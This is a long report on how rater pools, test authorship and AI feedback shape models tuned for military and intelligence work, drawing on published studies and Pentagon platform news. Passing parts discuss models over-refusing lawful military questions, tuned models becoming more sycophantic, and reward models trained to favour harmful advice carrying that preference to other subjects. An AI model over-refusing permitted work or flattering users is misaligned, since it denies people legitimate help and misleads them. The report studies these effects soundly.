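An unrepresentative pool of raters changes a model only if its members judge differently from the people left out. When different groups of civilians have rated the same answers, their ratings have mostly differed only slightly. Changing who writes a test, and what they look for in a question, can change the results much more. On one test of military questions, several models refuse more than 90% of the time, while on another every model refuses less than 2% of the time.

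### Models tuned on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment, training separate models on the ratings of different social groups. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, they recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers to questions about gender. The answers came from a chatbot without safety filtering, and some were openly hostile. Participants scored each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, helpfulness, sensitivity and stereotyping. Raters gave the same answer different scores about 85% of the time.

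Ali and colleagues report that men's odds of giving an answer a higher toxicity score were 18% lower than women's, and that Black raters' odds of giving a higher score for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White raters'. The gaps are smaller in percentage points. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of otherwise similar men would. If half of White raters found an answer emotionally aware, about 59% of otherwise similar Black raters would. Conservatives also gave higher scores for emotional awareness than liberals did, but not significantly different scores for toxicity. Country made no significant difference to any of the five scores.

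The researchers then trained seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about five percentage points more often than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on White raters' scores had a similar advantage over training on Black raters' scores. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, about a seventh of the 24-point drop from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

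Two of these results are surprising. Conservative and Black raters had found the original answers more emotionally aware, yet GPT-4o-mini scored the models trained on their ratings as less emotionally aware. Perhaps a group that approves of most answers gives the training less to correct. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring may match the standards of liberal and White raters, and a model trained by Black raters could still seem more emotionally aware to Black readers. The researchers found 85% agreement between GPT-4o-mini's scores and those of two human experts on 50 answers, but they did not ask each group to judge its own model. An agency that let a commercial model grade its cleared raters' work would also have trouble telling whether a low score reflected the work or the grading model's standards.

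How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 24 points when they kept every rating, 16 when they took a majority vote, and 4 when they kept only unanimous answers. Keeping every rating leaves more data, which could explain part of its advantage, but averaging the raters' scores lowered toxicity by 23 points even though it leaves one label per answer, as a majority vote does. Disagreement among raters therefore seems to contain useful information. If three naval specialists split two to one over a pair of summaries, the agency should probably keep all three judgments.

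The effects were also limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. Other fine-tuning has had broader effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a language model to prefer either coastal or Southern American teams, expecting the first version to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear political lean. The study used no human raters, so it provides little evidence about the size of any rater effect, but it does make it risky to assume that a model tuned by soldiers will adopt their political views.

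### Pooled ratings against a person's own

If people differ greatly in what they want from a model, they should clearly prefer one tuned to their own ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) provided data for testing this. Its 1,500 participants in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with chatbots and scored 68,371 replies. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, and the dataset includes samples that match the census populations of the United States and the United Kingdom.

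Two years later, for *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people, from 52 countries, to try four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. The researchers had tuned the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. The fourth was an untuned model with a description of the person in its instructions.

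| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Score compared with ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from tuning on human ratings, and adjusting the model to the individual added only 1.5 points. Using the description was worse than doing nothing, largely because it led to shorter replies.

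This is mildly reassuring about small pools, since it implies that other people's ratings can serve a person nearly as well as their own. But the pool covered 75 countries, and Kirk and colleagues did not test a model tuned by a narrow group. Participants also gave only about 46 scores each on average, which may be too few to learn how one person's preferences differ from everyone else's. The conversations were about whatever participants wanted to discuss, including their values, controversial subjects and their emotional wellbeing. People may agree about what makes a pleasant chat and still disagree about how to express doubt in an intelligence summary.

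Raters across the whole pool preferred longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. The two tuned models wrote longer replies than the others and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Although its raters came from dozens of countries, the model still picked up habits that its developers might not want. Cleared analysts may have learned to value brevity, which could make them better raters in this respect, but this is a guess.

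*DICES Dataset* (2023), an older collection on disagreement about safety, contains more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The raters came from a balanced mix of demographic groups and judged problems such as harm, bias and misinformation, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). Even with about 1,900 ratings per conversation, its creators cautioned that sincere differences of belief were still hard to separate from careless rating, poor task design and bad items. An agency comparing a few dozen cleared raters with a few dozen uncleared ones would find this harder still, and could mistake one group's misreading of the guide for a difference in values.

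### Large shifts on political questions

Studies of political opinion report much larger changes after tuning, but they can't show that the raters caused them. Santurkar and colleagues introduced an early way to measure such changes in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys and compared the spread of each model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The method shows which groups a model resembles but doesn't identify the cause.

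*VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites that work as evidence that training against a single reward model tends to make answers more uniform and narrow the range of views. This fits the exaggeration of majority preferences described in the previous section. If this is right, comparing average opinions could miss part of the damage, because a model can be close to a group's average opinion and still leave out most of the variety in its views.

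The biggest political shift appears in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compared three models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. Before tuning, all three were near the political centre and gave mixed liberal and conservative answers. Afterwards, all three answered much like strong Democrats and about as consistently as strong partisans. The paper attributes the lean mainly to tuning, not to the text the models were first trained on.

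However, tuning involves more than the raters' opinions. Developers also write guides, choose example answers and decide what a model should refuse. The result might reflect the opinions of mostly liberal raters, or conservative raters following the same guide might have produced a similar one. Ali and colleagues swapped liberal raters for conservative ones, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinions. Tuning can clearly have a large effect on a model's apparent politics, but how much of that effect comes from the raters' own politics is unknown.

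### When a few people write the examples

People who write examples can influence the data more than people who choose between two finished answers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied writers' influence in three sets of questions written by online workers, using BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards.

They first gave the model the code number of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It rose by less than two points each on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI, the largest set, and one of those gains could have been due to chance. The model could often work out who had written an example from the text alone. It recognised the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA well, but those of MNLI poorly.

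The researchers then tested the model on examples written by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by up to 10 points for some writers and rose for others. On MNLI, the largest drop was about five points.

To check whether some writers had simply produced harder questions, the researchers moved a small portion of a productive writer's examples into the training data. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference to accuracy on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets, which means the model had not learned the writer's habits there.

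The difference probably comes from the size and balance of the datasets. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote almost a quarter of them. MNLI had 380 writers and more than 400,000 examples, spread more evenly among the writers. A classified project would be much more like OpenBookQA. Today's models are trained on far more text before tuning and may depend less on one writer's phrasing, but using writers with clearances would not prevent the problem.

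Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training examples and the test. An agency with the 28 naval specialists in the earlier example might assign 20 to training and eight to testing, which would cut the weekly supply of training data by more than a quarter. The test could still overstate the model's ability if all 28 had learned to write in the same office.

### Two tests of military questions

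The closest evidence on people with security clearances concerns who writes tests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military. Its main test is a gold set, meaning human experts wrote every item without AI help. US Army veterans wrote the 221 queries, and the chief author had spent 20 years in Special Forces. They looked for questions that soldiers would really ask, and fairly often, and that models were likely to refuse.

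Refusal rates for the 31 public models ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and the median was about 65%. Some models also gave vague replies instead of answering, and MiniMax M2 did this 21.3% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that civilian models refuse military questions, but its own models also refused many of them. Teaching a model about military subjects evidently doesn't guarantee that it will discuss them. A 20-billion-parameter model that EdgeRunner had tuned for military work refused 96.7% of the queries, almost exactly the same share as the OpenAI model it started from. A second EdgeRunner model, based on one from the French company Mistral, refused 33.8%.

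In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech used models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to turn passages from public documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics into questions with three possible answers. People then checked that each correct answer matched its source, and reviewed the questions to keep out violent language so that individual words wouldn't set off safety filters. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

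One of the 519 questions describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians, and asks what limits the attack. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Of the other two answers, one would forbid any attack that kills civilians and the other would permit all such attacks.

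Of the 21 models tested, only six refused any questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, at 1.7%, or nine questions. Johns and colleagues counted any reply that didn't select one of the three answers as a refusal, so the low rates don't come from a narrow definition. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%.

Two models appear in both studies. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries and none of ARMOR's questions, while DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the veterans' queries and 1.3% of ARMOR's questions. The models' order reverses between the tests, although the difference on ARMOR is only seven questions. An agency using one test could reject a model that it would have chosen with the other.

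### How selection and authorship produce the gap

EdgeRunner also used language models to make two test sets, which help separate the effect of the author from the effect of the instructions. It calls them bronze sets because no military expert reviewed them. For Bronze Alpha, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote questions in 62 categories, such as drone swarms and geospatial intelligence, with the same three aims as the veterans. For Bronze Bravo, three other models wrote variations on the veterans' queries and scored them all, and the researchers kept the 1,500 with the highest average scores.

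The medians below are calculated from the published results. The ARMOR row covers a different group of models from the other three.

| Test | Who wrote it | How the items were chosen | Items | Median refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' gold set | US Army veterans | Realistic, common, likely to meet refusal | 221 | 65% | 98.2% |
| Bronze Alpha | One language model | Same aims, without expert review | 1,047 | 75% | 98.9% |
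| Bronze Bravo | Three language models, from the gold set | Highest scores from the same models | 1,500 | 33% | 84.7% |
| ARMOR 2025 | Three families of language models | Based on military rules, reviewed to avoid violence | 519 | 0% | 1.7% |

How the questions were selected seems to explain most of the gap. A language model with no military experience wrote questions that other models refused even more often than they refused the veterans' queries, because it was told to write questions likely to be refused. When tested on its own questions, it refused 98.9% of them. Johns and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove anything that might provoke a refusal for the wrong reason.

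The format probably matters too. To answer a soldier's open question, the model has to supply information that might be dangerous in other hands, whereas a multiple-choice test already contains the information and the model only has to pick a letter. Most of ARMOR's questions are probably also easier to answer safely because they are about what the rules allow, not how to carry out an operation. Neither study changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so their separate effects are unknown.

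Who writes the questions has a clearer effect on whether they make sense. Bronze Alpha contains many invented terms and questions that nobody could answer. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without identifying the carrier, a mistake a veteran would be unlikely to make.

This matters when an agency compares models. Across the models tested, Bronze Alpha's rates for answers, refusals and deflections correlated with the gold set's at 0.6 or above, where 1 would mean the rates rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was only 0.30 for replies in which the model claimed to lack information, because of the unanswerable questions. Even with a correlation of 0.6, an individual model's results can differ greatly between the two sets. Command R+ refused 80.8% of the veterans' queries but 27.6% of the machine-written ones, while one version of Grok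 4.1 refused 41.6% of the veterans' queries and 84.3% of the machine-written ones.

Bronze Bravo, which started from the veterans' queries, did better, with correlations above 0.9, so an agency could use it to put models in roughly the right order. But it would give a misleading estimate of how often models would refuse soldiers, because every model refused its queries less often than the originals, and the median refusal rate fell by half. The models that wrote the variations may have made them milder, or the scoring may have favoured milder ones. The 1,500 variations would probably also miss any kind of work the veterans overlooked.

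Small differences between authors can affect a test even when all the authors are AI models. In a study by Johns and colleagues, three model families drafted questions from the same kind of source text. Models made the most mistakes on the questions drafted by GPT and the fewest on those drafted by Gemini.

Both studies count a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for a lawful question about doctrine. But neither test includes requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect refusal score. The results also depend on the researchers' opinion of what counts as a legitimate question, and a humanitarian lawyer might have judged differently. To find out how often refusals get in the way of ordinary work, an agency would need a random sample of what its staff actually ask, which neither study used.

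### A judge that reacted to the subject

EdgeRunner's scoring method also shows a problem that agencies may face when they use AI to save expert time. Software first searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds one, a model judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the tested model lacks information.

FitzGerald and colleagues also tried using the judge without the search. It marked many complete answers as refusals or deflections, typically because the violent subject matter of the military test had triggered its civilian safety training and it strayed from the task. A human reader would have spotted the error in seconds, but an agency that looked only at the totals would have concluded that its model refused too much.

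The search may undercount deflections, because the software counts a reply as an answer if the model changes the subject without using one of the listed phrases. Three different judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, so swapping judges makes little difference, but they could all be making the same mistakes. The researchers checked results by hand while developing the method, but they had not yet measured the judge's accuracy against human labels.

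### How far the civilian findings carry over

The civilian studies compare people by sex, race, politics or country. Cleared raters may differ from other people more in their work than in any of these. The raters in Ali and colleagues' study were members of the public who judged rude answers about gender without professional training in the task. An analyst has spent years learning how to describe a source and how much doubt to express.

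The invented example in the previous section assumed a 70-point gap between analysts and briefers, but the gaps cited above from Ali and colleagues' study are roughly four to nine points. With a nine-point gap, raising one group's share of the pool from 50% to 80% would change the raters' overall preference by less than three points. Training could exaggerate that change, but the effect would usually be far smaller than in the invented example.

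So if cleared raters differ from the public only as much as men differ from women or conservatives from liberals, an agency has larger problems, such as the wording of its guide. Differences that small seem likely in ratings of politeness, clarity and general helpfulness. They are less likely on questions about the use of force, where the surveys of officers and cadets discussed earlier found real divisions, or on professional habits such as hedging.

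The findings on test writing carry over better to cleared work. Geva and colleagues' result depends on a few people writing most of the examples, which is normal in a small compartment. The military tests also involve people with relevant experience, though veterans don't necessarily hold clearances. These results give an agency good reason to find out how a test's writers chose the questions before relying on the score.

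### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared cleared raters with anyone else, but an experiment could do so without classified material. Researchers could write fictional reports like those in the naval example, have a model summarise each set twice, and give the same pairs of summaries and the same rating guide to four groups: working intelligence analysts, cleared annotators with no experience of analysis, retired analysts whose clearances have lapsed, and members of the public. A difference between the working analysts and the annotators would suggest that professional training affects ratings. If the retired analysts agreed with the working ones, an agency could use retired analysts for unclassified tasks without losing much.

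The number of raters needed is manageable. The researchers would need about 1,570 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between them, if both groups are near an even split. If each rater gave 40 labels, with the within-rater correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, each group would need 116 people and about 4,600 labels. At $26 a comparison, the working analysts' labels would cost around $120,000. Because the task needs no particular compartment, the agency could recruit from thousands of people instead of 28.

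The researchers would then train one model on each group's labels, and several more on random samples of the same size from all the groups combined. If the groups' models differed no more than the random-sample models did, the pool's composition had no measurable effect on that task. To avoid the difficulty with GPT-4o-mini, people from all four groups should judge the finished models without knowing whose labels each was trained on. The researchers could also include declassified reports about past events, since the known outcomes would show which group's model had the right level of uncertainty.

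A second experiment could explain the gap between the military tests. Veterans, uncleared academics and a language model would each write some questions that models are likely to refuse and some that avoid violence, in both open and multiple-choice form. That makes 12 combinations, and existing tests cover three of them. The easiest first step would be to turn the veterans' 221 queries into multiple-choice questions and see how often models still refuse.

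## Which rating work can be done without a clearance

A single rating often combines several judgments, and only some of them depend on classified information. An analyst who picks the better of two assessments may have checked a number against a classified image, evaluated the argument and judged the writing. An agency that separates these judgments could give many of them to uncleared experts, if it can find realistic unclassified material for them to rate.

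### One missile site, five judgments

Suppose a model assesses a fictional missile site using a classified satellite image, an intercepted call between two officers and a defector's account of the fuel store. It concludes that the site has six mobile launchers and will "likely" be ready to fire within 12 hours of an order. It also suggests a strike, although a village is 400 metres away.

A cleared writer prepares a version for uncleared raters by moving the site to a fictional country, changing the numbers and replacing each source with an invented one of the same type. The model writes new assessments from the invented sources, and the raters compare these assessments.

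| Part of the rating | Question | Who could answer it on the fictional version | What still needs a cleared rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the sources show six launchers? | Any careful reader | Checking real assessments against real sources |
| Reasoning | Does "within 12 hours" follow from the fuel deliveries? | A missile engineer or retired analyst | Steps that rely on secret data about the missile |
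| Style | Is the main judgment first, and the doubt clear? | An editor or former policy official | Anything covered by a classified guide |
| Law and doctrine | Does the strike advice take account of the village? | A humanitarian lawyer | Classified rules of engagement |
| Value judgment | Is a false alarm better than a late warning? | Anyone whose opinion the agency wants | Cases where a secret fact changes the stakes |

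Factual accuracy is the hardest thing for raters without clearances to judge. They can teach the model to report only what its sources contain, but they can't check whether it correctly counted the launchers in classified material.

The parts also overlap. Raters need the whole fictional file to judge whether "likely" is the right word, because that depends on the evidence as well as on style. The agency then has to combine the separate scores. If it simply adds them, elegant prose would make up for a wrong launcher count. It could instead reject any assessment that fails the factual check before counting the other scores.

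This could save a lot of time. If a full comparison takes ten minutes and the factual check takes four of them, the 28 naval specialists in the earlier example could do 1,680 checks a week instead of 672 full comparisons. They could finish a set of 10,000 pairs, each judged three times, in about 18 weeks instead of 45. The four minutes is a guess, and the real saving may be smaller because specialists would still have to read both assessments.

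### Where to find realistic material

Commercial satellite images are the closest public substitute for secret ones, and the Pentagon planned to test its classified training on them first. Private analysts already publish assessments of real missile sites from such images, so some uncleared people can judge this work. But the images are often less detailed than the government's, and intercepted calls have no public equivalent. A model tuned only on images would get no practice at weighing a photograph against what an officer says on a call. The agency would also have to make sure its questions didn't reveal which real sites interest it.

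Invented scenarios can include every type of source. Their writer also decides what is true, so raters can check whether the model was right and not only whether it sounded right. But invented scenarios can be too tidy. Real files contain duplicates, mistranslations and reports that turn out to be about another site, and a writer has to add these deliberately. Writers who have seen a real file may copy too much of it, and those who haven't won't know what to include. EdgeRunner's test, for example, contained machine-written questions that couldn't be answered.

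Declassified archives contain real analysis of real events, often with a known outcome. They are mostly old, though, and officials chose what to release, so the sources and methods still in use are probably missing. A language model's pretraining data may also include the outcome, so output describing a Cold War missile site as nearly operational may come from a history book instead of reasoning from the file.

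The agency can also redact real outputs. This keeps the model's actual mistakes, which a fictional version may not reproduce, but often removes what a rater needs. An uncleared engineer can't judge a readiness estimate if the fuel deliveries are blacked out. Redaction also changes an output's length, which can affect raters' choices. If one assessment loses four sentences and another loses one, raters may prefer the second just because more of it is left.

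### When harmless items add up to a secret

A dataset can be unsafe to release even when no single item in it contains a secret. Under Executive Order 13526, which sets the main US classification rules, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection itself meets the standard for classification. For example, one description of a fictional missile site reveals little, but two hundred written by the same office might show which missiles it worries about and which types of source it relies on.

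MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security vendor Broadcom. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. When someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of military weaknesses that none of the documents contained. Lee sells products for this kind of problem, but the example is realistic. It shows that a rater's question can lead a model to generate sensitive information that wasn't in its source documents.

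A reviewer can't check every combination. A set of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and at a minute each, reviewing them would take about five person-years. There are far more combinations of three or more items, so the reviewer has to guess which ones matter. The agency can reduce the risk by dividing the items among several groups of raters, but the supplier would still hold the full set, and the reward model's training data would still contain it.

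The order, as published by GovInfo, also covers people who create something sensitive without the authority to classify it. A government contractor who believes new information needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A rating company that spotted a worrying pattern in its own data might therefore have to stop using that data for a month.

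Sanitising material takes cleared people's time too, so it helps only if they spend less time on it than they would have spent rating:

cleared minutes saved = (pairs × raters per pair × minutes per rating) − minutes spent sanitising and reviewing

Suppose that rewriting the missile file takes an hour of cleared staff time and a second cleared person's review takes 15 minutes. If three uncleared raters then spend ten minutes each judging one pair of assessments, the agency has used 75 minutes of cleared time to save 30. If they judge 20 pairs based on the same file, it saves 600 minutes, a net gain of 525. An agency should therefore write a modest number of detailed scenarios and reuse them, including for each new supplier's model. If it reuses them too much, however, the reward model may learn the quirks of those few files.

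### Whether preferences learned in one field hold in another

Unclassified stand-ins are useful only if a reward model trained on them still scores the better answer higher on classified material. No public study has tested this, but several from the past two months have tested transfer between other fields.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. People confirmed which answer in each pair was better. Guessing would score about 50%. Reward models trained on preferences from other fields scored 62.6% to 78.3%, while the best general language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

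Their scores don't fully support that conclusion, because the reward models were small and Claude is presumably much larger. Judging by their names, some of the reward models appear to be built on small general models that were also tested, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Starting model | General model's score | Score of a reward model built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 56.2% | 71.4% |
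| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 75.7% | 78.1% |

Training on general preferences seems to have helped with law in all three cases, by a lot for the weakest model and by two or three points for the others. Two other reward models built on the same Llama 3.1 model performed about as well as that base model, or slightly better. So the training carried over to law to some extent, but it added little to what a competent model could already do.

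Most of the leading models did worse on writing than on recalling legal rules, which is discouraging for intelligence summaries. Giving the judge a reference answer raised Claude's overall score to 91.8% but lowered the writing scores of two of the five models tested. A cleared expert's reference answer may therefore help a judge more with checking facts than with choosing between two drafts.

Skill in using sources may transfer better. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained two small models on general examples of answers that stick to supplied documents or decline when the documents don't contain the answer. Both models became better at judging legal answers without training on any legal preference data. Adding legal data did not consistently help, partly because the answers in the legal pairs differed in length, which distorted the training. This is the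 most encouraging result for fictional missile files, since staying within the sources takes much the same skill whether the country is made up or real.

Good training in one profession can improve a model's work in others. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) improved a reward for medical answers and used it to train a language model. The model's score on hard finance and legal tasks rose from 18.9 to 25.5 out of 100, and 5.3 of those 6.6 points came from improving the reward. Its score on a broader set of professional tasks rose by eight points.

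Other gains are much smaller. *RM-OPD* (2026) combined specialist training from three fields in one reward model, which raised its score on ordinary chat from 59.4% to 61.0%. Training on the three fields together in the usual way lowered the score to 58.1%, but it did better than this method on one test of creative writing.

Bad preferences learned on one subject can spread to others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models trained on 1,000 pairs to favor harmful medical or financial advice. On other subjects, such as law and home safety, the medically trained model scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs and the financially trained one in 95%. These training sets were extreme, and an agency's stand-ins would not be deliberately harmful. But if raters of fictional strikes learn to disregard harm to the village because nobody lives there, the reward model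 could also give such harm too little weight in real cases.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models also lose accuracy on harder questions and on answers written by a different model. One study it covers tested a type of training that skips the separate reward model and found a drop of up to 7% when the model changed. An agency that collected preferences on one supplier's answers might have to test those preferences again after switching suppliers.

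This evidence supports using stand-ins for reasoning, style and the handling of sources, with a check on real classified pairs before anyone relies on the result. If the reward model agrees with cleared experts about 80% of the time, checking 246 independent pairs is enough to estimate that rate to within five points. If three experts each spend ten minutes on every pair, the check takes 123 hours, or just over a week of the 28 specialists' spare time.

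### Ratings from GenAI.mil

The Pentagon already has a far larger group of people reading AI answers at work. Its unclassified GenAI.mil platform had 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). Fortune reported 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of 3 million. In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer said more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These counts may not be comparable, because The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the June figure as daily use and DefenseScoop did not.

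It is not clear that anyone uses their ratings for training. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) rules out training on ChatGPT Mil data only for the company's "public or commercial models". Google's safeguards similarly keep the department's information out of its public models, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. Both statements seem to leave room for training a separate government model on this data. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon appears to have said whether the platform stores users' ratings for that purpose. In a DefenseScoop review, a user credits the developers with listening to feedback, but discusses new features rather than training.

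GenAI.mil would be a natural place to collect comparisons of model answers. Users can put the same question to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to get what the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls "a first, second and third opinion". If they agreed to record which answer they used, each such question would give the agency a preference. Some users could also judge whether answers comply with policy. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, planned to retire its old policy search tool in June and move that function to GenAI.mil, where users can compare an answer with the regulation. But the platform also handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive though not secret, so the agency couldn't simply pass the records to an outside rating company.

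Volunteered ratings would be biased in several ways. People who like AI probably use it more, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of employees used it at all. Much of the work is administrative, so the ratings would cover contract memos more than missile sites. DefenseScoop reported that the platform launched without comprehensive guides or formal training, and users may reward confident answers they haven't checked.

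People also choose when to respond. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Of 2 million users, 26,000 would leave a rating, and 31% of the ratings would be negative although only 10% of users were dissatisfied. Having more users would not correct this bias. The agency could ask a random sample of users to rate an answer, which would take each of them a few seconds, and compare the results with the volunteered ratings.

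### The classification pilot

If officials classified less, or released old files faster, agencies would have more real material to show uncleared raters. The classification pilot that Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered in October 2026 might eventually help, because it also covers declassification, according to ExecutiveGov. In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for delaying the release of important information. The pilot uses an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make.

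DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing it by hand would take roughly 2,900 person-years, so software is the only realistic way to get through it soon. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could correct labels that are too strict or too lax, but could also make mistakes faster. He also warned that adversaries could piece together a secret from many separate releases. A tool that judges one document at a time would miss this compilation problem.

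The memo's 180-day period ends on 3 April 2027. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) had described a rollout by 24 November 2026, but there appear to be no public results on ACME's accuracy or how much it has released. There is also no sign that officials intend it to supply material for rating AI models.

ACME may also need cleared raters of its own. An older proposal, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System*, describes a tool that would suggest a classification for each new record. If an official disagreed, specialists would decide, and the tool would learn from their decision. If ACME learns in a similar way, the people correcting it will need access to the documents it classifies, and some of them may be the specialists whose time the agency hoped to save.

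## How far AI feedback can replace cleared raters

AI feedback means ratings that a language model produces, usually from written instructions. A model does not need a clearance, so one already running in a classified enclave can read the missile file and compare two assessments of it without taking any of the 28 specialists' time. People still have to write the instructions and check how well the model applies them. Both tasks have proved difficult in medicine, where the evidence is best.

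### From a rubric to a reward

The usual starting point is a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. For the missile file, a cleared specialist might award points to an assessment that counts six launchers, names the source of the 12-hour estimate and mentions the village, and deduct points if it treats the defector's account as confirmed. For broader questions, such as how blunt the writing should be, a few general principles may be enough.

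The main model then writes two assessments. A model judge reads the file, checks both assessments against the rubric and picks the better one. Software stores the choice as preference data, and developers train a reward model on it as they would on a person's choices.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two refinements to AI labeling. The order of the answers can sway AI judges, especially small ones, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They also recorded the judge's probabilities instead of a plain choice, so the reward model can learn from a 60% to 40% label that the two answers were close, which it can't learn from a human rater's single click.

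Developers can also skip the reward model and have the judge score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. When Lee and colleagues compared the two methods using the same small judge, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time. But the judge has to run throughout training, and computing power in an enclave may be limited.

An agency could later use the judge in another compartment, because the judge reads the file without being trained on it. The reward model is trained on the file, so anyone who works with that model may need access to the file's compartment.

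### The first comparisons with human raters

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten written principles to train Anthropic's chatbot to be less harmful. They asked a helpful chatbot for answers to harmful requests. The chatbot criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers, and a judge model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness.

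The method used human labels for helpfulness but none for harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. The crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suited a chatbot designed to explain its objections.

Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read a list of ten principles to see what a model is being trained to do, which nobody can work out by reading tens of thousands of human comparisons. An agency's lawyers could review such a list in an afternoon. But Bai and colleagues chose their own principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and recommended that a wider group write the principles for real use.

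Lee and colleagues at Google made the missing direct comparison by training one model on human preferences and another on an AI judge's. People preferred the human-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI-trained model. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two trained models directly, neither had a significant lead. The AI-trained model gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the human-trained model.

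The AI judge agreed with human raters on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how well the AI judge did, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the human rater was very confident. The task was also to judge summaries of Reddit posts, which almost anyone can do.

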